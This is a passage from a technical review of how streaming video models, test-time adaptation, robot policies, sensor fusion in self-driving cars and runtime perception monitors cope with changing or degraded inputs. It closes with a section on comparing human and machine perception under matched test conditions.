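Keeping every frame of a long video would take too much memory. Some systems keep only the last few frames, while others compress older frames or retrieve them when a question needs them. *Thinking in Streaming Video* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkStream, which writes a short note about each new stretch of video. ThinkStream keeps the notes but deletes frames once they fall outside a fixed window, so the model can no longer check a mistaken note against them.

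Giving a model more history does not guarantee better answers. In *WorldCompiler*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a trained model its full history through a general-purpose memory. Its score on OST-Bench, a test about scenes that a camera explores, went from 58.5% to 58.0%. They argue that such models have to infer in one step both what the current view shows and how it changes their earlier conclusions.

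In the WorldCompiler system, a VLM reports only what the new frames show, and ordinary code then applies one of five rules to a stored value.

| Rule | What the code does | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Adds newly observed events to the total | How many push-ups so far? |
| Max | Keeps the highest running total reported | How many penalties so far? |
| Persist | Keeps a "yes" permanently | Has a plant appeared? |
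| First | Keeps the earliest time | When did the door first open? |
| Replace | Takes the latest value | Is the door open? |

If the camera passes a plant and then turns to a desk, the VLM reports that no plant is visible. The persist rule keeps the earlier "yes", so the system still answers correctly that a plant has appeared.

WorldCompiler, which builds on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, raised that model's score from 80.5 to 87.0 on StreamingBench, from 59.0 to 70.1 on OVO-Bench, and from 50.5 to 60.3 on OST-Bench. The OVO-Bench score rose by 16 to 17 points on questions that require information from different times, but by only 0.1 points on questions about the current view.

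The update rules account for only a small part of these gains. The full system also had extra training and received up to 32 frames at a time, compared with 4 for the original model. When Hu and colleagues kept the VLM's reports the same and changed only whether the code stored values between questions, storing them raised the OVO-Bench score from 64.7 to 67.1. In the full system, the rules added 1.65 points.

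The max rule can also preserve a mistake, because it never lowers a count. In one football video, the system had stored a count of two penalties when only one had taken place, and the count stayed wrong until a second penalty occurred. Choosing between "max" and "replace" is like choosing Q in a Kalman filter, because it determines how easily new evidence can change the stored value. WorldCompiler makes this choice from the wording of the question, using fixed rules that cover only some questions.

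Even a good update rule cannot use frames that the model has not received. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOSS-Video-Preview* that many streaming models stop taking in frames while they write a reply. If a reply takes five seconds and a zookeeper unlocks a gate one second into it, the model cannot begin to correct itself for another four seconds. Their model handles frames and text in separate channels, so new frames can affect a reply partway through. It also learns to output a silence marker when no reply is needed. With 256 frames per video, it started replying about five times as fast as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately it corrects itself.

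### How a correct answer gets lost

Looking at more evidence can make an answer worse. In *Supervising the Visible State*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that first answers from the latest four frames. It measures its confidence by the margin between the two highest probabilities for the start of its answer. If the margin is below about 0.998, the system adds up to 16 earlier frames and answers again. If the two answers disagree, it also looks at a broader selection of frames from the video's history.

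One question was which description best fitted the first actions in a clip. The correct answer was that someone was dispensing paint onto a plastic sheet covering a canvas.

| Frames used | Answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 4 | D (correct) | 0.51 |
| 20, including earlier ones | B | 0.12 |
| 29, from a broader history | C | 0.24 |

The system replaced D with B and then B with C, although its margin for D was the highest. Its rule accepts a new answer unless the margin has fallen by more than about 0.51. This tolerance can make sense, because the margin may fall as frames are added even when the answers are equally accurate. The first answer may also have been partly lucky, since the latest four frames began eight seconds into the video and the question was about the start.

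Across OVO-Bench, looking further corrected 318 wrong answers and made 141 right ones wrong, so revising helped overall. In 72% of the remaining errors where at least one set of frames had produced the right answer, the system had held that answer and then replaced it. A stricter rule for replacing answers might not help, because it could also block good corrections. When the researchers removed the margin rule and accepted every new answer, the score barely changed, from 69.77 to 69.75.

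### When the model itself changes

Test-time adaptation has to improve a model without correct answers to learn from. Tent, an influential method from 2021, uses the model's own uncertainty instead. For each picture, it calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the same quantity that *MedQ-Deg* applied to repeated answers. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. After each batch of pictures, Tent tries to lower the average entropy by slightly adjusting only the scale and shift of the network's normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within a standard range. It also recalculates the averages these layers use to fit the current batch.

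Confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones, so this can work. But the formula contains no correct answers. With two classes, let p be the probability of the first class and s its log-odds, log[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The slope of the entropy is then

dH/ds = −s × p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore moves s further from zero without changing its sign. If a picture of a pedestrian in fog scores 60% for "no pedestrian", adapting to that picture raises that score. The adjusted parameters also affect every other picture, so the scores of similar pictures tend to move the same way.

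*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often networks predicted particular classes before and after this kind of adaptation. The hospital rows are for breast tissue slides classified by a network trained at another hospital.

| Test pictures | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, densest fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
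| Slides from hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Slides from hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |

Fog probably makes many pictures look a little like geysers. The network already predicted "geyser" far too often, and adaptation amplified the mistake until the network labelled almost every picture a geyser. At hospital 4, where the initial bias was milder, the same method nearly removed it.

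As a remedy, Nielen and colleagues reduce the influence of pictures in classes that the network predicts often. If it labels 85% of slides normal and 15% tumour, each normal slide gets a weight of 1 ÷ (2 × 0.85), or 0.59, and each tumour slide gets 3.33, so both classes have equal influence. With one type of network, average accuracy on the slides rose from 87.4% without adaptation to 96.5% with their method, compared with 87.9% for Tent.

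The remedy is less reliable when the true mix of classes changes. In a test on ImageNet-C where one class dominated each batch, another type of network scored 42.2% with the remedy's default setting and 53.0% with Tent. Averaging the predicted shares over a longer period raised the remedy's score to 56.2%. An evaluator cannot tell from predicted shares alone whether a network has become biased or geysers have become common.

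Entropy can also fall without any change in the answers. According to *ZeroSiam* (2025), a network can inflate its scores, which has the same effect as temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. Evaluators should therefore check calibration as well as accuracy after adaptation.

Adaptation often helps a great deal. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared three methods on small images with 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths, or 75 conditions. One of them, Tent, raised average accuracy by 13.3 points. With the strongest impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, accuracy rose from 27% to 67%. Tent lowered accuracy in six conditions, all mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus that the model already handled well. With the mildest change in brightness, accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

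Recalculating the normalisation averages without minimising entropy gained 12.2 points, so most of Tent's benefit came from that simpler step. Other methods, such as the one *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) proposes, try to make entropy minimisation safer by ignoring pictures the model is unsure about. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's comparison, a different method with such a filter gained 12.3 points, almost the same as recalculating the averages alone. The filter may have excluded so many pictures that entropy minimisation had little effect.

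None of these 75 conditions produced a collapse like the one with geysers. The test had only ten classes, in equal numbers, and batches of 200 pictures, which made a lopsided mix much easier to avoid. An evaluator should adapt a system to the mix and order of pictures it will process in use, and restart from the same saved copy before each run, because an adapting system's answer for one picture depends on the pictures before it.

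### Timing a revision

To time a revision, an evaluator first has to determine when the evidence supports a new answer, which may be later than the change itself. If a traffic light turns green at 10 seconds but a lorry hides it until 12 seconds, timing should start at 12 seconds.

Suppose the evaluator asks for the light's colour once a second from 12 to 21 seconds. The system answers "red" from 12 to 14 seconds, "green" at 15 and 16, "red" at 17, and "green" from 18 on.

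| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay until the right revision | Time from sufficient evidence to the first correct answer | 3 seconds |
| Delay until the answer settles | Time from sufficient evidence to the start of the final run of correct answers | 6 seconds |
| Stale answers kept | Share of answers that repeat the old one before the first revision | 3 of 10 |
| Correct answers abandoned | Number of switches from a correct answer to a wrong one while the evidence still supports the correct one | 1 |

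Evaluators should separately report cases in which a system never revises its answer, because leaving them out would make the average delay between a change and the revised answer look too short. The test also needs sequences in which nothing relevant changes, since a system that constantly switched answers would also have short delays. Answering "cannot tell" while a lorry blocks the view is correct and should not count as abandoning an answer.

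The abandonment rate is the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong. On OVO-Bench, the system that lost the paint answer abandoned 141 of 1,829, or 7.7%. The recovery rate is the share of initial errors that the system corrects when further frames lead to the right answer, which was 318 of 447, or 71%. A system that never revised would score 0% on both.

Early answers need a separate category. Liu and colleagues trained ThinkStream with a reward for timing,

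reward = max(0, 1 − |response time − correct time| ÷ w)

where w is the largest error that still earns something. An answer two seconds early earns as much as one two seconds late. For an evaluator the two are different, because the early answer is a guess and the late one is merely slow. Wang and colleagues, who built MOSS-Video-Preview, warn that a model can also raise its accuracy by waiting until an event is long over. Asking at fixed times prevents this.

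The last measurement is how well the system recovers when an old condition returns. The evaluator compares accuracy under that condition before and after an intervening change, and records how long the system takes to regain its earlier accuracy. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent on a series of distortions without resetting it. Its accuracy under one kind of noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other distortions. They did not test a return to undistorted images, which would matter for a car leaving a fog bank.

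### Changes before and during a task

A test that sets the conditions before a task begins cannot measure any of these delays. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 models that control a simulated robot arm, using 22 kinds of change set before the task and 20 that occur during it. Changes set beforehand lowered success by an average of about 32 percentage points, and changes during the task lowered it by 26.5. The two sets contain different changes, so these averages don't show which type of test is harder.

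The comparison is clearer when the same kind of change is made before the task in one test and during it in another. When the researchers moved the place where the robot had to put an object, a model called LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time if the move came before the task and 29.2% if it came during it. Changes to the camera had the opposite effect, with 6.3% success when made before the task and 60.8% when made during it, so one kind of test can't replace the other. A likely reason for the difference is that a robot already heading for the old place has to abandon its plan, whereas a camera that shifts midway has already provided some normal views.

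To test whether models use new images after a change, the researchers compared how often models succeeded with live images and with a frozen image from just before the change. When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with the frozen one. In undisturbed tasks, live images raised its success rate by about 51 points. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* subtracts the benefit in undisturbed tasks from the benefit after a change, which gives −46.1 points here and an average below zero for all five models in this test. A score can be negative even when live images help, because they can add little to the success rate of a model that almost always fails after a change.

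Looking more often did not reliably help the robots. Across five kinds of change, their average success rate was 21.6% when they carried out each planned sequence of movements in full before looking again. It rose to 24.1% when they also looked halfway through, but fell to 19.2% when they looked after every eighth of the sequence.

The researchers also tried three ways of recovering after a change. Pausing the robot raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five models, perhaps because some disturbances pass by themselves, but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Returning the arm to its earlier position made little difference to those four models and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 32 points. Replaying movements from an undisturbed run lowered success for all five, by 17 to 41 points, because those movements suited the scene as it was before the change. Success in these tasks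 also depends on how well a model controls the arm, so a failure does not show that the model missed the change. To distinguish missed changes from poor control, an evaluator would need to record the model's estimate of the object's position over time, which many of these models do not output.

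## Vehicles whose cameras, lidar and radar degrade

Most self-driving cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, partly because the same conditions rarely affect all three equally. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews how each kind of sensor works and goes wrong.

A camera records colour and brightness in fine detail, which makes it the best of the three sensors for recognising objects. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from the geometry of the scene. Darkness makes the image noisy, fog and glare reduce its contrast, and dirt on the lens hides part of the view.

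Lidar typically sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but fog and rain scatter the pulses and some surfaces absorb them. The resulting cloud of points is thinner and sometimes includes false points.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, direction and speed of whatever reflects them. It works well in darkness and bad weather but produces far fewer points than lidar. A wave that bounces off several surfaces on its way back can create a ghost, which is a detection of an object that isn't there.

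Sensors that work perfectly can still give a vehicle wrong information if they are misaligned. If a camera has rotated by one degree relative to the lidar, the positions they give for a pedestrian 50 metres away differ by about 0.9 metres. Timing errors have a similar effect. If a car is approaching at 20 metres a second, an image that is a tenth of a second late shows it 2 metres farther away than it is.

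### Missing data and misleading data

When a loose cable stops a camera's images, the software can easily detect that they are missing. But a camera with mud over half its lens keeps delivering images of the usual size at the usual rate. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) calls such a sensor "corrupted but present". The software converts its data into the same format as good data, so later stages cannot detect the problem from the format.

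A system can handle a missing sensor just by relying on the others, but if a sensor is misleading, the system first has to detect that something is wrong, then work out which sensor is at fault and whether any of its data are still usable.

Thai and colleagues measured how much detection worsens on KITTI-C, a set of driving scenes with artificial faults. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more real objects and falls when it makes false detections. One camera–lidar detector scored 85.9 for cars in the original scenes, but 34.6 in snow, 42.0 in rain and 45.1 in fog.

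The researchers then added small networks that correct the camera and lidar data just before the detector uses it, and left the rest of the detector unchanged. Its scores rose to 54.7 in snow, 62.2 in rain and 60.3 in fog, with no loss in clear conditions. The improvement is large, but the scores are still more than 20 points below the clear-weather figure. The researchers trained the added networks on artificial faults, so they could help less in real weather.

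### From separate readings to one set of objects

In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to two existing lidar–radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF.

1. One network converts the lidar and radar points into features, which are lists of numbers describing each small block of space. Another network does the same for each small patch of the camera image.
2. The system estimates how far away the contents of each image patch are, and uses this to place the camera features on a map of the road seen from above.
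3. It stacks the camera map on the lidar–radar map, and a small network merges them. In 3D-LRF, each cell of the map has 256 numbers from the camera and 1,536 from the lidar and radar.
4. A final network searches the merged map for objects and outputs a box, a label and a score for each one.

The simplest fusion methods merge sensor features the same way for every input. They do not give camera features less weight when snow covers the lens, although the merging network may learn to discount some of the odd patterns that snow produces.

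Other systems calculate one weight per sensor for each input, so that less reliable sensors count for less. But a single weight is too coarse when dirt covers half the camera lens, because a weight of 0.5 would halve the influence of the clean part of the image as well as the dirty part.

*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze et al., 2025) weights lidar more heavily close to the car and radar more heavily farther away, and learns during training how quickly to shift between them. The weighting does not depend on the weather, so lidar gets the same weight at 60 metres in fog as in clear air. Any adjustment to the weather must come from other parts of the system, which include an infrared camera that provides its own light and can exclude glare from nearby fog. SAMFusion beat the next best method by 17.2 points at detecting pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away in dense fog, but the extra camera may account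 for some of that improvement.

### A reliability map for each image

RAF, which stands for Reliability-Aware Fusion, estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each location in the camera's feature map. Before the camera features go onto the road map, the system multiplies each of them by

0.2 + 0.8R

A feature with R = 1 keeps its full strength, one with R = 0.5 keeps 60%, and one with R = 0 keeps 20%.

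Training such a map is difficult because nobody has labelled which pixels are reliable. Park and colleagues instead gave each image one of three labels: clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. They then used lidar and radar to work out the details. For each block of space that contains lidar or radar points, the system finds the matching place in the image and compares the two sets of features:

similarity = (cos θ + 1) ÷ 2

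Here θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as directions in space. Training pushes the similarity towards 1 in clear images and towards 0 in fully blocked ones. This step uses no partly blocked images, but the trained system still tends to produce high values in their clear areas and low values in their blocked areas. Small misalignments could spoil the match, so the system searches a 5 by 5 window of locations and keeps the highest similarity.

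A small network then learns to predict these similarities from the camera features alone. While the car is driving, the system needs only this small network.

The researchers tested RAF on K-Radar, a collection of real drives in varied weather. The table gives average precision for detecting cars in bird's-eye view. In the "ordinary camera" rows, the detector uses a camera but no reliability map.

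| Detector | Clear images | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, no camera | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, ordinary camera | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, no camera | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, ordinary camera | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| 3D-LRF, RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

When the camera was fully blocked, both detectors did worse with an ordinary camera than with none, which is direct evidence that misleading data can be worse than missing data. With RAF, both scored almost exactly as they did without a camera, which is the right response to an image that contains no information. On partly blocked images, RAF did better than either alternative, so it seems to have used the clear parts.

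Comparisons between columns are less meaningful because the drives took place on different roads with different traffic. For example, L4DR without a camera scored higher in fog (89.7) than in normal weather (76.8), but fog is very unlikely to have improved its performance.

RAF's success depended on the labels, apparently because rewarding correct detections alone doesn't teach a network which parts of an image to trust. L4DR's overall score was 78.6 with an ordinary camera and 82.0 with full RAF, but only 76.4 when the researchers trained the map solely by rewarding correct detections.

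The gains also depend on the measure. In heavy snow, RAF raised L4DR's score from 53.8 to 60.4 on a measure that views the scene from above, but only from 37.0 to 37.8 on a stricter one that includes height.

RAF estimates reliability only for the camera, and Park and colleagues leave lidar and radar to future work. RAF would probably miss some camera faults too. If the camera froze and kept sending the same sharp image, RAF would most likely estimate that the image is reliable, because the network that predicts the reliability map takes only the current camera features as input.

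### Injecting faults

Real sensor faults are rare and hard to reproduce, so evaluators usually add artificial ones to recordings of normal drives. Each recording and its altered version form a matched pair.

Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit with 94 routines for this purpose: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. They sort faults by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. The cause affects which safety standard applies. ISO 26262 covers equipment that malfunctions, such as a sensor with dead pixels, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as an undamaged camera in fog.

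Each routine has four levels of severity and can add a fault for a continuous run of frames. The toolkit labels every frame with the type of fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor, so an evaluator can measure how long a system takes to respond when a fault begins and to recover when it ends. The routines imitate the symptoms of faults rather than the physical breakdowns that cause them, so the quality of the results depends on how closely the imitated symptoms match real ones.

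Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, tested five camera–lidar detectors with ten kinds of fault at three severities. Their main measure is resistance:

resistance = score with the fault ÷ score without it

The score combines detection accuracy with errors in position, size, direction and speed. The table averages resistance over the three severities and gives the mean and range for the five detectors.

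| Fault | Sensors affected | Mean resistance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer laser beams | Lidar | 0.69 | 0.63–0.79 |
| Misalignment | Both | 0.73 | 0.69–0.81 |
| Fog | Both | 0.73 | 0.58–0.81 |
| Frozen frames | Both | 0.77 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Snow | Both | 0.78 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Motion blur | Both | 0.84 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Fewer lidar points | Lidar | 0.88 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Missing camera frames | Camera | 0.95 | 0.84–0.99 |
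| Darkness | Camera | 0.96 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Excess brightness | Camera | 0.97 | 0.94–0.99 |

Frozen frames and misalignment lowered the detectors' scores by about a quarter. Each image and each set of lidar points could still look normal by itself, so a check that examined each sensor separately could miss both faults.

Faults that affected only the camera did little harm because these detectors get most of their information from lidar. TransFusion, for example, uses lidar alone to find places where an object might be. It kept 98.5% of its score with missing camera frames but only 63.3% with fewer laser beams. This reliance on lidar also explains why the table shows little difference between missing and misleading camera data.

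The most resistant detector, CMT, averaged 0.87 over all ten faults, and the least resistant, DeepInteraction, averaged 0.80. Beemelmanns and colleagues point out that CMT was trained partly on examples with one sensor missing and keeps the data from the two sensors fairly separate, whereas DeepInteraction mixes them early. These are plausible explanations, but the detectors differ in too many ways for five results to confirm them.

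The densest fog in the test cut visibility to about 50 metres. A detector that stops reporting a car 70 metres away in that fog may be responding correctly, even though this lowers its resistance score. An evaluator could instead score only objects that still produce a usable signal in at least one sensor, and separately check whether the detector's confidence falls for the other objects.

### The RoboSense Challenge

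In the 2025 RoboSense Challenge, 143 teams competed to make robot perception more robust. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's five tracks, two of which are closely related to degraded sensors in cars.

In one track of the competition, vision-language models answered questions about driving scenes, some of them shown in damaged images. The winning team scored 61.0 out of 100 overall, compared with 43.5 for the organisers' baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the final phase, the winner got a perfect score on questions about the damage but only 53% on multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene, where the baseline got 79%. A model can therefore be very good at recognising image damage without being good at interpreting what remains visible.

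The other track tested whether a lidar detector still works when the lidar is mounted somewhere else on the car. The winner's mean average precision was 0.784, compared with 0.605 for the baseline. That is an improvement of about 30%, or 18 percentage points, which Kong and colleagues report as 18%. The winner's average error in objects' speed was 2.6 metres a second, compared with 0.6 for the runner-up. An error that large could matter a great deal for braking decisions, but it did not affect the ranking, which used detection precision.

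None of the five tracks tested systems that fuse camera, lidar and radar data, so the challenge provides no direct evidence about how well such systems handle a failing sensor.

### Why extra sensors may not help

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether having both a camera and radar protects a car when either one fails. They used five systems, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance, and degraded either the images or the radar data while leaving the other intact.

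Strong image degradation cut the mean average precision of CRN, one of the object detectors, by about 25%, while the most harmful radar degradation cut it by about 8%. The difference was larger for the three distance estimators. Their average errors rose by 13% to 21% under the most harmful radar degradation. Under the most harmful image degradation, these errors at least doubled in all three and more than quadrupled in two.

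In the paper's tests, even moderate degradation caused serious errors. At the mildest setting of one test, distance error rose by 251% for the worst of the three estimators and by roughly 50% and 100% for the other two.

The results for object detection may understate the problem, because the researchers altered images from only one of each car's six cameras, the front one. Both detectors' scores levelled off at about the same value under nearly every kind of strong degradation. That would happen if the detectors missed almost every object in the front view, despite intact radar, but still detected objects in the other five cameras' views.

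Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how the systems use radar. The object detectors generally first look for candidates in the images, then keep only the radar points that match one of them. Faulty radar points therefore do little harm, but accurate ones cannot reveal an object that the camera has missed. High robustness to radar faults is partly excessive invariance, since a system that ignored radar completely would get a perfect score on that test.

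A fairer test of fusion would include scenes in which only one sensor provides enough evidence. For example, an evaluator could blur a pedestrian in the image, leave a strong radar return, and check whether the system still reports an obstacle. The evaluator could also add a radar ghost to a scene with a clearly visible, empty road, to check whether the system treats every radar return as an obstacle.

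### Monitors that run while the car drives

Fusion can hide a fault without identifying it. A detector with RAF may output correct boxes with a blocked camera, but those boxes give the car's other components no indication that the car now depends on lidar and radar alone. Many systems therefore have a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks perception while the car is driving and triggers a safer action when it finds a problem.

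Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that examine different kinds of evidence. Some check the input, for example with a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images, which rebuilds unusual ones badly. Others check the perception network's internal activity. Monitors can also look for implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian who keeps appearing and disappearing between frames, or compare the outputs of several networks. A monitor with access to lidar can check whether the shapes detected from camera images match the lidar points. This works for position and shape, but a few lidar points cannot show whether a traffic light is red.

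A monitor may also have to detect whether the car has left its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. A map can easily show whether a road is on the approved list, but the limits of perception are harder to check because learned systems lack a precise specification. Engineers therefore usually score each input for how unusual or uncertain it is, and choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Some alarms will be false, since unfamiliar inputs can be safe.

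Evaluators count two kinds of error:

false-alarm rate = correct outputs that the monitor rejects ÷ all correct outputs

missed-alarm rate = wrong outputs that the monitor accepts ÷ all wrong outputs

One common method is to set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs, then measure how many wrong ones it catches. A monitor can score well on this measure and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose perception is wrong in 100 of 10,000 frames and the monitor catches 80 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 correct frames, or 495, so only 80 of its 575 alarms, about 14%, correspond to wrong outputs. At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm about every two seconds.

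Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, but it would delay the response to real faults. It would also remove fewer false alarms than if errors in each frame were independent, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to cause the same mistakes.

Counting frames also gives every error equal weight, even though missing a pedestrian may be fatal and mistaking a tree for a street lamp may change nothing. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulations that run the same drive with and without a monitor, which makes it possible to measure how many dangerous events the monitor prevents and how often it stops the car unnecessarily.

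The action after an alarm matters too. Handing control to a human is dangerous if the driver has no time to react, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. Sometimes a milder response is enough, such as switching to a backup sensor or, as Ferreira and colleagues suggest, reporting "vehicle" when the evidence still supports that label but the system cannot tell a car from a truck.

### Waymo on California's freeways

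Public records of real failures usually describe what a car did rather than what its perception system reported. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

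The DMV cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, so the problem had returned after an attempt to fix it.

Waymo responded that the incidents on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. Safety problems had now halted its California freeway rides twice in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

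These accounts do not show whether perception failed. The cars may have failed to detect the cones and signs at the construction site, detected them without working out that the lane was closed, or represented the closure correctly and still chosen a path through it. The accounts also do not mention fog, darkness or a faulty sensor, so they are not evidence that degraded sensors caused the incidents.

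The traffic break is even harder to classify. A car could correctly detect every police vehicle and its speed, yet treat them as slow traffic that it may overtake. That is a perception failure only if the perception system is supposed to recognise a traffic break as well as locate the vehicles.

Waymo's logs could help settle the question if they record which objects and closed lanes the perception system reported at each moment. An investigator could then replay the drive in simulation and give the planning software a correct description of the scene. If the simulated car still entered the construction zone, planning would be at least partly at fault. If it stopped or changed lanes, the original error was probably in perception.

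## Putting people and machines through the same test

Anyone who claims that a perception system sees better or worse than people is comparing two scores, and the human score depends heavily on how researchers collected it. The people who took the CounterCount test, for instance, had first passed a short trial with altered pictures. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduce visual question-answering tests. Fifty-two gave no human score. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested, and only one gave the screen resolution.

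### What has to match

To measure how much viewing conditions matter, Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten published tests, reduced each to two answer options, and gave them to 100 people online. Each picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds, usually too short for the eyes to move, or for as long as the person wanted. The question appeared either only after the picture or both before and after it.

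| Viewing time | Question only afterwards | Question beforehand too |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Twenty models answered the same questions as people. Thirteen did better than people who had only a glimpse and didn't know the question in advance, and six did better than people who knew the question and could take their time. Seven models therefore count as better or worse than people depending on the conditions under which people were tested, which most papers leave out.

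No human viewing time exactly matches a network's single pass over an image, as Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people unlimited time and showing them the question first, because a VLM also gets the question along with the picture. People who learn the question afterwards have to answer from memory. Brief viewing can instead be used to test whether people perform more like VLMs when they have too little time to search a picture. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) predicts that they would, but does not test this.

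Telling a model to answer as a person would is no substitute for testing people. Kang and colleagues told 12 models to predict what a person would answer under conditions such as an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instruction changed 9% to 60% of the models' answers but brought them no closer to the answers people had given.

The number of answer options matters because of guessing. On 192 of the questions, people with unlimited time and advance knowledge of the question scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original, longer lists. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from n options, then

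accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

Guessing from the original lists would score about 25%, so n is about 4. The two scores then give nearly equal values of k, 0.47 and 0.44. A model that scored 65% with four options would look worse than people who scored 73.6% with two, even though its k would be higher (0.53).

Image size made little difference to human accuracy overall, which varied by only 2.7 points between pictures 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide. But on V\*, a test about small details in large pictures, people scored at most 61%, compared with a published human score of 99%. The people in Kang and colleagues' study could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see on their screens, though a model given the full file would still receive them.

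Practice is the hardest thing to match, since adults have years of visual experience. Earlier researchers had trained small networks to judge whether shapes in a picture were the same. The networks did poorly, although people learn such rules from a few examples, and the researchers concluded that the task probably requires feedback connections like those in the brain. Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a deeper network without feedback that was pretrained on ImageNet. With 28,000 examples, it did well on all 23 problems in the test. With 1,000, it did worse on same-or-different problems than on spatial ones, but nobody knows how a person with no visual experience would do after 1,000 examples.

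### Two conclusions that a change of procedure reversed

In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. From the last recognisable version to the next one, the share of people who could name the object fell by 0.71 on average. For computer-vision programs, the average drop on the same pairs of images was only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lacked.

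But they had chosen the crops at the point where people began to fail. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a neural network in place of the people, and on the crops where the network began to fail, its drop was 0.99. Other researchers had found that people showed only a small drop on crops chosen for a machine. So both can lose recognition suddenly, but at different crops. The network's drop is not necessarily steeper than people's, because the 0.99 measures one network's probability, while the human figure averages over many people, who may each lose the object at a slightly different crop.

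How people are asked to respond can matter just as much. Another group made garbled voice commands that a speech-recognition program could transcribe. When the group asked people to write down the commands, nobody succeeded, and the group reported that 0% had understood them. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, gave people easier ways to show what they had heard. For each of their five experiments, they recruited 100 people and offered two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

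| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Pick the speech clip over the same clip played backwards | 70.6% |
| Judge whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the choices shown after the clip | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

By the guessing formula, 67.6% corresponds to knowing about 35% of the answers. That is well above 0% but far from full understanding, and the phrases in that experiment came from the 20 clips that listeners had classified most accurately. The experiments used sound, but the same problem arises with pictures. Someone who cannot name an object in fog might still pick it correctly from two options, so an evaluator who asks people to name the object but lets a model choose between options will underrate the people.

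### Why equal accuracy can hide different behaviour

Funke and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 to tell whether an outline among scattered lines was closed or had a gap. It was right 99.95% of the time, and people were right 88% of the time. When the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. People scored 91% with white lines instead of black. Line colour is a background condition here, so the network was excessively sensitive to it. Testing the network only on the original kind of image would have missed this, and might have suggested that it had learned what a closed outline is.

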